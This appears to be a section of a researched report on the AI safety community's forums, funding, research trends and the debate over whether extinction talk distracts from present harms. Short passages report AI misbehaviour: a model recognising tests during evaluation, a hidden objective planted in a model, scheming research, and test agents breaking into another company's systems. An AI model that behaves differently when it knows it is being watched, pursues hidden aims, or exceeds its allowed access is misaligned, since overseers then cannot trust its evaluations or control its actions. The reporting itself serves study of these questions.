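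### How posts rise and fade

LessWrong's standard list of recent posts uses a formula from Hacker News, a technology news site. Hacker News describes it as dividing a story's points by a power of the time since someone submitted it:

ranking score = karma / age^g

The exponent g sets how quickly posts fall in the ranking as they age. If g were 1.5, a three-day-old post would need about 5.2 times as much karma as a one-day-old post to rank equally, and a week-old post about 18.5 times as much. A post that does badly on its first day may therefore never reach the readers who would have liked it.

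The same formula has different results on Hacker News because the voting rules differ. Users there can't vote stories down, and a user's karma is roughly a count of upvotes minus downvotes, so votes carry about equal weight. In the example above, the ten newcomers would give the story 10 points and the two established users could only flag it. But Hacker News also demotes "overheated" discussions, which might easily include arguments about human extinction. We can't tell from the rules alone whether a wider range of ideas about AI succeeds there.

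Forum staff also influence what people read. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, a June 2024 announcement from the LessWrong team, explains that the site boosts posts on rationality and on how the world works. The team introduced this boost when it seemed that "AI content was going to eat everything". These defaults make AI less prominent on LessWrong but don't favour one view of AI over another.

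The announcement also introduced a front page on which software recommends half of the posts. In early tests, readers clicked on 20 to 30 percent more of what the software suggested, but this was because it showed them the posts with the most sensational titles. The team then made it choose half of its recommendations from posts more than a year old. Votes didn't help solve the problem, because readers seemed to upvote sensational posts at least as readily as others. This is a good reason not to treat karma as a measure of quality, even when nobody is voting on ideological grounds.

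LessWrong's moderators also choose about three posts a week to feature and email to subscribers. The list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and over half usually opened the email. A moderator's choice could easily bring a post more readers than a few strong votes would.

*The Featured page* announced an experimental EA Forum homepage of posts that staff consider most likely to change how people use their money and careers. The staff expected to choose about six posts a week. To limit the effect of their own biases, they also include nearly every post that passes 100 karma, which they expected to add about two more. Featured posts have to engage with effective altruism's way of thinking, but they don't have to agree with it. The staff exclude most posts about the community, so many criticisms of the forum itself wouldn't qualify.

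One user objected that the new page would create an echo chamber by giving popular posts even more readers, but acknowledged a personal interest because the page was unlikely to feature their own questions. Another pointed out that fewer posts might reach 100 karma once the default page stopped showing them. If so, the staff's safeguard would weaken as the page succeeded.

### Membership of the Alignment Forum

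Anyone can post on LessWrong, subject to moderation, but the Alignment Forum is much more selective. In 2021 it had about 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's work from LessWrong. According to the forum's FAQ, administrators were likely to offer someone membership only after several existing members were excited about their work, even if that work was excellent professional research on alignment.

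People who aren't members of the AI Alignment Forum can submit posts for review. In *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, the forum promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence explaining any rejection. The post appears on LessWrong during the review and stays there whatever the decision, so a rejected post is less prominent but still public.

Becoming a member of the Alignment Forum seems to depend partly on already knowing the right people. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator listed three usual routes: writing good comments that members promote, being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work, or attending an event whose participants the team thinks should get membership. These are reasonable ways to find competent people, but they all favour those who already move in the same circles as members.

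*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes an outsider's failed attempt to join the forum. Its author had helped write summaries of 70 papers on interpretable machine learning, which appeared on the forum, but he couldn't answer comments there because the moderators had refused him membership after what he called a "long and opaque process". An administrator replied to the post that the team almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work that it considered good. He added that an application was really a submission of information, and that applicants shouldn't expect a quick reply.

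The forum's founders wanted a place where people with a shared background could talk without repeating the basics. Strict membership probably helps with that, but it is less suited to checking that background for mistakes.

### What the leaderboard can show

LessWrong publishes its users' lifetime karma. The top 50 of the 183,988 users listed have about 1.68 million points between them. Yudkowsky comes first with 161,838, nearly a tenth of that total and about ten times as much as the user in fiftieth place. A user's strong vote counts for more as their karma rises, but Yudkowsky's is worth only 13 points, compared with 9 for the fiftieth user.

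A few people have earned a lot of approval, but these figures are a poor measure of who influences AI discussion now. Yudkowsky wrote almost daily when the site was new, so he has benefited from arriving early and from cumulative advantage. Karma also comes from posts on every subject, and a user can collect it through thousands of brief comments. Users who left years ago keep a high rank even though they no longer vote.

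People who rank high on the leaderboard can still disagree with each other. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher ranked 23rd, has been considerably more optimistic than Yudkowsky about making AI safe.

A better study would look at how people vote. LessWrong displays each post's vote count alongside its karma, so a researcher could identify posts whose scores depend on a few strong votes. For example, a post with 60 karma from 20 votes averages three points per vote. No normal vote is worth that much, so some of the votes must have been strong.

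In *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, Kniejski (2025) examined posts published on both the EA Forum and LessWrong. After accounting for EA Forum karma, he found that posts about AI safety attracted more interest on LessWrong than posts about other causes. Among AI safety posts, those about risks, predictions and hypothetical scenarios had the fastest rise in LessWrong karma as EA Forum karma increased.

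This pattern would reward writers for describing possible futures. But Kniejski used EA Forum karma to measure quality, and karma may only reflect popularity with a similar audience. Authors also chose which posts to publish on both sites. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* uses the example of invertebrate suffering to argue that if only a small minority of effective altruists consider a cause important, posts about it will get little karma however valuable they are.

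### From the forums to jobs and research

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how these forums fit into a larger system. In their account, effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others with related interests have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four places where this happens:

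- Web forums and career advice, through which newcomers meet the community and decide where to work.
- Forecasting, which produces estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- AI safety research, which turns the community's concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions that the organisers have chosen.

To show how the parts connect, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the online debates. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings. Later, colleagues, journalists and officials begin using ideas that the student first met on a forum. Ahmed's team thinks careers like this help keep the community influential even when one of its institutions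 fails. In 2022, for example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its charitable Future Fund dissolved, but the community carried on.

The study explains well how a set of ideas can spread without anyone coordinating it. But it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed, because it doesn't compare AI safety in depth with other communities, such as AI ethics, and most research fields have their own conferences, prizes and career advice. How someone came to believe that AI could cause extinction doesn't settle whether the belief is true, but it does affect how much weight to give to agreement within the community. If a hundred people all learned an argument from the same book and forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of a hundred people who reached it independently.

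### A few large funders

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the growth of the field's funding. It began with a small group of private donors. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy soon became the field's main grantmaker, with about $330 million in grants by 2023. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, its term for AI that would change society profoundly. (The two totals may cover different kinds of grant, so adding them could be misleading.)

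These sums are large for the field but small compared with the industry's spending. Transformer puts the computing cost of training one leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, so training a single model could cost as much as everything Open Philanthropy had given to the field by 2023.

Concentrated funding affects which ideas are heard because researchers rejected by the main funder have few other places to apply. Suppose any one grantmaker has a 10 percent chance of funding an unusual proposal. If ten grantmakers judge it independently, the chance that at least one will fund it is about 65 percent. With only one grantmaker, or ten who think alike, the chance is 10 percent. More funders would therefore help only if they had different opinions.

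Grantmakers' opinions probably matter more than usual in this field because they can't easily measure results. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction can happen only once, so nobody can compare grants that prevented it with grants that didn't. Funders must rely on indirect signs of success, which they choose based on what they already believe about AI.

Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI say it helped the company speed up dangerous research. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave a safety-minded funder some influence over the company. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant, and later evidence is unlikely to settle that.

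The forums depend on donors too. LessWrong lists donations totalling about $4.4 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the site. The two largest donors, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, who both made their money in cryptocurrency, gave nearly half of that. Several donors are also among the 50 users with the most karma, including Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. The groups of people who write for the site, rank its posts and pay for it therefore overlap, though this isn't evidence that money buys votes or favourable treatment.

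### Insularity and its defenders

Transformer argues that this closeness has made AI safety too insular. Researchers and funders often live in the same few cities, work in the same buildings and date each other. As a result, Transformer writes, people may mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can dominate the field's priorities. One of its examples is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand an AI system by studying its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language researchers also complained that newcomers were reinventing existing methods because they took little part in mainstream conferences.

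Another example concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. Some researchers worry that studies of scheming read too much into what AI systems do, as scientists did 50 years ago with apes they taught sign language. They also say that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expect very powerful AI soon.

Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The outlet therefore had a financial reason to be gentle, which makes the criticism more credible in one respect. But even this prominent complaint about Coefficient Giving's influence was published with its funding.

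People who defend the system usually cite its speed first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". A researcher can publish an experiment on a forum and read detailed objections the next day. Traditional peer review also has serious problems in computer science, where some overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to do their reviews.

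The Alignment Forum's founders described reader ratings as a form of peer review. That seems too generous, since a reader can vote in a second without checking anything or giving a reason. Long comments are a better substitute for peer review, if someone with the right expertise decides to write one.

The forums also try to separate approval from agreement. On the EA Forum, readers can vote on whether they agree with a comment without affecting its karma or position. LessWrong developed the feature and still called it an experiment in July 2022. With separate votes, readers can reward a well-argued comment that they think is wrong, but they can still use the karma vote to punish it.

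Effective altruists and safety researchers also disagree openly about whether Anthropic and OpenAI have done more good than harm, whether companies should pause, and how hard it will be to control advanced AI. Lightcone closed one of its core programmes because its leaders doubted that it was doing more good than harm and feared it might be speeding up AI progress. Both the complaint about Alignment Forum membership and the administrators' answer appeared on the team's own site.

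These disputes are good evidence that members can challenge the leaders and the main funder. They are weaker evidence that the community is open to people who reject its premises, because nearly everyone involved accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

The strongest part of the defence is the community's record of taking up neglected questions. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". The field had no degrees or established experts, so funders could only support people without conventional credentials. Governments now pay for alignment research, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Alignment research would probably have started later if it had needed ordinary academic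 approval.

The first people to study a question can still get it wrong. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of the early researchers at Yudkowsky's institute and at Bostrom's in Oxford had technical backgrounds in AI, so their concepts might not fit real systems. Many more people now have the relevant expertise, so there is less reason to rely on a small group to judge new work.

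Some alignment researchers are trying to change this. *An Alignment Journal* announces plans for a dedicated journal on the grounds that peer review in the field is fragmented and that individuals have too little incentive to review. A journal could give careful criticism more weight than a quick vote, but if its reviewers come mainly from the forums, they will probably share many assumptions with the people whose work they review.

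## Has research on AI narrowed or split into separate camps?

The worry that reviewers and authors share too many assumptions extends beyond AI safety forums. Critics say that AI research as a whole has converged on a few methods and subjects, and that AI safety researchers rarely work with AI ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI systems. AI research has clearly converged on a few methods, but the evidence that it covers fewer subjects is mixed. Safety and ethics researchers do tend to work apart, though less than the best-known statistics suggest.

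### Measuring the variety of a field

To measure variety, researchers usually sort papers into topics with software and then look at how the papers are distributed. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used three measures:

- Balance depends on how evenly the papers spread across topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher total means more concentration.
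- The Rao–Stirling index also takes into account how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results. Topics that often appear in the same paper count as close.
- Weitzman's measure uses only the distances. It joins the topics into a family tree and adds up the lengths of the branches, so a topic counts in full even if hardly anyone works on it.

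Suppose a field has three topics: images, language and symbolic logic (the older approach of programming explicit rules of reasoning). Images and language are close, at a distance of 0.2, and logic is 0.8 from both.

| Share of papers on images, language, logic | Concentration | Rao–Stirling | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.42 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
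| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

If most researchers leave logic for images and language, the Rao–Stirling index falls by almost half. If they leave language instead, the index rises slightly, although the papers are just as concentrated. Weitzman's measure doesn't change, even if only one paper on logic remains.

### AI research before ChatGPT

Klinger and colleagues applied these measures to AI papers posted in a large online archive by August 2020. They found that balance and the Rao–Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning took off, then stagnated from 2017. (Deep learning trains large networks of artificial neurons to find patterns in data.) The pattern mostly held when the team changed how it identified AI papers, used different topic software or sampled the same number of papers from each year. Weitzman's measure gave less consistent results.

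The team calls this "broadly consistent with the idea of a narrowing". That seems too strong, because a field that stops broadening is still broader than it used to be. The measures are also relative, so a topic can decline on them while gaining papers every year. This matters a lot because 60 percent of the field's papers had appeared after 2018.

In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on advertising, recommendation systems and the efficient use of chips, and less on health, law and ethics.

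The difference is less certain for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each published, and again found that companies tended to be narrower. But only three of their twelve estimates for balance and the Rao–Stirling index are clearly different from zero. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations, although these rankings are imprecise too.

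Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others, even after the team adjusted for subject, year and number of institutions. Companies could therefore be steering the rest of the field toward their own interests. The study didn't test this, which would require checking whether researchers change subject after citing or working with a company.

### Benchmarks and monoculture

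Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the dominance of deep learning to how AI researchers evaluate each other's work. The researchers mostly use benchmarks, standard tests that anyone can take. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Researchers train a system on some of the digits, measure its accuracy on the rest and compare their results on a public leaderboard.

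In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remember when the field was a small community funded by "patient money" from DARPA, the American military's research agency, which required no particular results. They judged a demonstration largely by whether any machine had done such a thing before. Benchmarks took over in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the community was growing quickly and people could no longer keep track of progress through their acquaintances. By then, DARPA had used its money and authority to make common tests the norm.

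Benchmarks affect which methods researchers choose. Suppose the leading method scores 90 percent on a test, while a new one scores 80 but could reach 95 after five years of work. A doctoral student who adjusts the leading method may set a record within months, but may have nothing to publish for years if they choose the new one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who call improving proven methods "the safest research choice" when only record scores earn good publications. Deep learning benefits most because its scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. Several other machine-learning methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014.

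Record scores may not mean much. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should count for more than scores, points out that the winning method often depends on which test researchers use. Random variation between training runs can also be larger than the improvement they report.

Defenders of benchmarks can point to the same history. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and treats the deep learning revolution as their triumph. Deep learning had been neglected. Many of its main ideas dated from the 1950s and 1980s, but they needed large datasets and powerful graphics chips. Once those existed, ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, gave deep learning a public test in which it beat the established methods.

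So benchmarks can end a monoculture as well as sustain one, but they only help a challenger that can already beat the dominant method. A student whose method needs five more years of work still has to find someone to fund it. Koch and Peterson accept that deep learning has brought "incredible achievements" but complain that the field neglected explainability, ethical harms and energy use. The original mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 makes it harder to argue that researchers backed the wrong method, but it doesn't resolve those concerns.

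### Measurements from 2026

The clearest recent evidence of concentration comes from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which counted papers at five leading AI conferences.

| Papers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With a language-model keyword | Under 340 | 3,720 |
| All others | Over 8,390 | 16,080 |
| Total | 8,733 | 19,800 |

The share of papers on language models rose from less than 4 percent to 19 percent in three years. Papers on diffusion models, which mostly generate images and video, rose from about 128 to 2,101. But the number of papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled, so language models didn't reduce the total amount of other work. The keyword also indicates a paper's method more than its subject. A paper that uses a language model to diagnose cancer and one that uses it to translate poetry would both count.

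Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared random pairs of papers on a scale from 0 (identical vocabulary) to 1 (no vocabulary in common). In computer science, papers became steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, while mathematics and physics hardly changed. The trend began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2022, so researchers' use of chatbots is unlikely to be the main cause. Judging by the slopes the team reports for scientific terms, the average distance between papers fell by only about 0.016 over the decade.

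Bekkerman's team studied all of computer science, which can seem to narrow just because AI makes up more of it. Suppose the distance between any two AI papers is 0.90, and the distance between every other pair is 0.98. If AI grows from a fifth of computer science to three-fifths, the average distance falls from 0.977 to 0.951, even though AI research hasn't narrowed.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, reach the opposite conclusion, that AI research is "broadening, not converging". They measured Shannon entropy, another measure of balance, in papers from May 2023 to April 2026. It stayed at about 7.9 bits, the same as a field with roughly 240 equally popular topics. That is good evidence against a collapse in variety, but it doesn't support the claim that research is broadening.

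Their sample is also skewed towards variety. It contains only papers that Hugging Face users had voted for, about 2 to 3 percent of the archive's new papers, and the team found that papers with unusual combinations of topics got twice as many votes as conventional ones. A language model wrote the topic labels without a fixed list, so two names for the same topic could count as two topics.

None of these teams applied Klinger and colleagues' measures to recent AI papers, and Hao and colleagues studied only the natural sciences. Research has clearly converged on deep learning and language models, but these studies do not firmly establish that people are using them to answer a narrower range of questions.

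### AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, argue that AI safety and AI ethics researchers have split into groups that don't work together. They searched 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442.

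Roytburg and Miller classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. They also classified authors by the keywords in all their papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations on papers were between members of the same camp, a tendency that sociologists call homophily.

That figure means little without the percentage to expect by chance. The paper doesn't give that percentage, though it reports that the difference from chance is statistically significant. Among authors with at least two papers and only one kind of keyword, 55 percent are in safety and 45 percent in ethics. As a rough estimate, if people in two camps of those sizes chose co-authors at random, about 50 percent of collaborations would stay within a camp (0.55² + 0.45²). The observed 83 percent is well above that, so the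 camps are real, but the split is less extreme than "over 80 percent" makes it sound.

Roytburg and Miller also describe these as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right under their own definitions. A paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords, which is impossible, so homophily among such authors would be 100 percent by definition. The 83.1 percent must therefore include mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the network. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer camp, since their separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) combine to exactly 83.1 percent if everyone belongs to one of two camps.

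The method also tends to put co-authors in the same camp whatever their preferences, because a joint paper on bias, for example, counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. Random labels don't have this effect, so comparing the real network with a randomly labelled one exaggerates the divide.

The paper's other well-known claim is that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. The detailed results are about authors instead, and show that the best-connected 5 percent account for 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two camps. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network, rather than from a divide between safety and ethics.

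The number of co-authorship steps between researchers gives a more useful picture. The table shows the percentage of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random, which indicates some separation. But an ethics author is less likely to be within five steps of another ethics author than of a safety author. This looks more like a closely connected safety community and a loosely connected ethics one than two isolated camps.

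The keywords are another weakness. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "human feedback" all count as safety terms, so a paper that explains why a bank's software refuses loans to women could match both lists, or only the safety list if it doesn't use terms such as "gender bias". The network also leaves out the 78 percent of authors who had only one paper in the collection. These choices could make the camps look closer or further apart than they are.

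Leaving out preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and forum posts probably makes the camps look closer than they are. Much AI safety research appears only in these forms, and the safety researchers who publish at conferences are probably the most likely to meet people from AI ethics.

Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide between safety and ethics research partly to the dispute over whether concern about extinction distracts from present harms, and partly to engineers' complaints that calls for justice are hard to turn into working software. They don't test either explanation. They also don't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, which might be just as separate. They studied co-authorship instead of citations, so they may have missed researchers who read the other group's work but don't collaborate with it.

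### Changes within AI safety

AI safety has shifted from theory towards technical work. A July 2026 dataset sorts 323 events in the field's history, such as new organisations, grants and major publications, by type of work. Foundations and strategy, which covers philosophical arguments about superintelligence and mathematical theories of ideal agents, fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. Technical work on actual AI systems rose to about 60 percent.

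The 67 percent in the early period is six of only nine events, and the 6 percent in the later period is about five of the 82 events that weren't grants or investments. The dataset therefore shows that other kinds of work grew, but it doesn't show that people stopped doing this kind. Its compiler also warns that the number of events reflects how much people recorded rather than how much happened, and that recent years were searched in much more detail. Some decline is still plausible, since in 2024 Bostrom's institute in Oxford closed and Yudkowsky's moved from technical research to communications and policy.

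A topic can also stop being treated as AI safety because the research succeeded. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, when reinforcement learning from human feedback was already a standard way to build commercial chatbots. Counting only papers labeled as safety research could miss most of that growth.

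### Why interpretability became popular

Mechanistic interpretability has grown quickly too. The same dataset includes keyword counts of papers in the online archive:

| Year | Mechanistic interpretability | AI safety overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | – |
| 2021 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 |

From 2021 to 2025, the number of interpretability papers grew 9.5-fold and the number of safety papers 10.9-fold. Interpretability doesn't seem to have taken over the field, though the two counts come from different searches, so dividing one by the other doesn't give an exact share. Interpretability grew more slowly than AI safety as a whole until 2024 and faster in 2025.

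Dan Hendrycks blamed the surge in mechanistic interpretability research on Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. Transformer also quotes a more everyday explanation from a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Some academics who already studied language models took up the field because of demand from students. If some of them mainly relabeled their work, the paper counts exaggerate how much new research there was.

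Grant records don't clearly support the claim that funders created the trend. The dataset lists about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, out of $764 million total. Its compiler estimates that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants would predict. But the records leave out company salaries, so Anthropic could have paid for a lot of interpretability research without appearing in them. Private investors also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company.

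Researchers may instead have moved into interpretability because they had better tools. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret. Outsiders could then do work that had required a large laboratory's resources, and the number of papers rose from 257 that year to 657 the next.

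The tools have also produced results. In a 2025 test at Anthropic, researchers uncovered an objective that others had hidden in a model. In May 2026 the company published a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. When Anthropic used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found signs that the model had recognised a test in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, compared with less than 1 percent of transcripts from ordinary use. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

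These results make it hard to dismiss interpretability as just a fashion, but they don't show that it deserved so many researchers. Useful tools attract people who want to solve a problem, but also people who want a popular subject and a supervisor. Evidence is mixed on whether the field will stay popular. Du and colleagues found that the typical AI topic loses half its share of attention within a month of its peak, but that mechanistic interpretability had settled at a stable level by April 2026. However, Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on the subject.

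## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree partly about attention. Many people in AI ethics think that warnings of human extinction distract journalists, officials and funders from the harm AI already does. In the best experiments on the question, people who read such warnings did not consistently become less worried about present harms. There is little sign so far that the warnings have reduced news coverage of those harms, or funding and legislation to address them, though this is harder to establish.

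### The distraction argument and its mirror image

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender make the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list present harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. In their view, AI companies justify talk of extinction with poor research that draws regulators toward "imaginary scenarios". Executives can then sign a statement about the end of humanity and make what Hanna and Bender call toothless voluntary promises to the White House, while the harmful products stay on sale.

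In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

The argument is strongest when it doesn't assume that extinction is impossible. Blake Richards and three co-authors supplied a mechanism in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. People and institutions can attend to only a few things at once, and they take cues from each other about which ones. If a dramatic danger attracts the first few journalists and officials, others follow, and a company that prefers distant rules to immediate ones has a reason to keep the story going. A real danger could displace others in this way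 too. (Richards and his co-authors were mainly worried about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, which are not AI harms at all.)

Many critics add that the danger isn't real. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls talk of existential risk "speculative ideology" because none of the conditions for that risk, such as AI systems that improve themselves, had appeared. Since December 2025, however, Anthropic has said that its model is speeding up work on its successor, and OpenAI's test agents have broken into another company's systems. Neither event shows that extinction is likely, but both weaken the argument that there is no sign of the conditions for it.

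Calling talk of extinction a distraction is partly a judgment about how serious the danger is, so two people could agree on how attention moved and still disagree about whether anyone was distracted. Officials who spend less time on biased hiring software so they can work on preventing extinction may be setting priorities correctly if extinction is a serious possibility. If it's a fantasy, any time they spend on it is wasted, even if present harms get no less attention.

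Companies also have reasons to emphasize either extinction or nearer problems, depending on what they sell, which complicates the claim that the extinction story serves them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions shouldn't crowd out nearer problems. Meta releases powerful models for anyone to download, which strict rules against catastrophic risk could have prevented.

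People who fear extinction complain that present harms draw attention away from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" derailed the effort to prevent a catastrophe. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers tend to dismiss such fears as overblown. Some who fear extinction also say that the focus on bias and misinformation has given "safety" a bad name in Washington, where many Republicans associate both subjects with censorship. Howard Lutnick's complaint about censorship when he renamed the American AI safety institute lends some support to this claim.

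Commercial hype may also draw attention away from present harms. Stories that present AI as a productivity miracle outnumber those about any kind of danger, so coverage of product launches could be taking space from both extinction and discrimination. The two camps may each be right about different places, since talk of extinction could displace bias at a summit while news about chatbots displaces both topics in the business pages.

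### Scarce attention

The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk worked out the theory behind all these complaints in *The rise and fall of social problems* (1988). They treated public attention as a scarce resource that social problems compete for in arenas such as the news media. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has limited pages and reporters, and a legislative committee has limited hours. *Celebrity status* reproduces a summary by Geels and Penna, in which a few problems become celebrities, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive, and most remain on the margins.

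Hilgartner and Bosk's theory doesn't imply that talk of extinction must push present harms aside. AI harms compete for attention with every other problem, including crime and the price of housing, so more coverage of AI could displace a subject unrelated to computers. They also describe links between arenas that make a problem grow. A hearing about extinction might prompt a newspaper to assign a reporter to AI, and that reporter might then investigate facial recognition.

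In the model, drama also helps a problem get attention, which gives extinction an advantage. But a problem must stay dramatic to remain on the agenda. Warnings about a future event are hard to keep fresh, while wrongful arrests and lawsuits provide new victims and events to report.

The Covid pandemic let researchers test whether a sudden new threat displaces an old one. In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguished two hypotheses: that people have a limited supply of worry, so that fear of one threat reduces fear of another, and that they have a limited supply of attention. In data from the United States, Italy and China, as attention to Covid and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not.

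*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) likewise found little evidence of falling concern about climate change. It surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and in the second survey they considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid.

The comparison with AI is loose, because extinction and discrimination are dangers of the same technology, while Covid and climate change are separate problems. But in both cases, people can stay just as worried about a problem while reading, talking and writing about it less, so a survey that finds steady concern can't rule out a loss of attention.

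### The experiments on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument on individual readers in three online experiments. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| Date in 2024 | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1 February | 3,000 Americans |
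| 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 13 June | 4,800 Americans |

Participants in three of the groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they happened.

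The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they also calculated P values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
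|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
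| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
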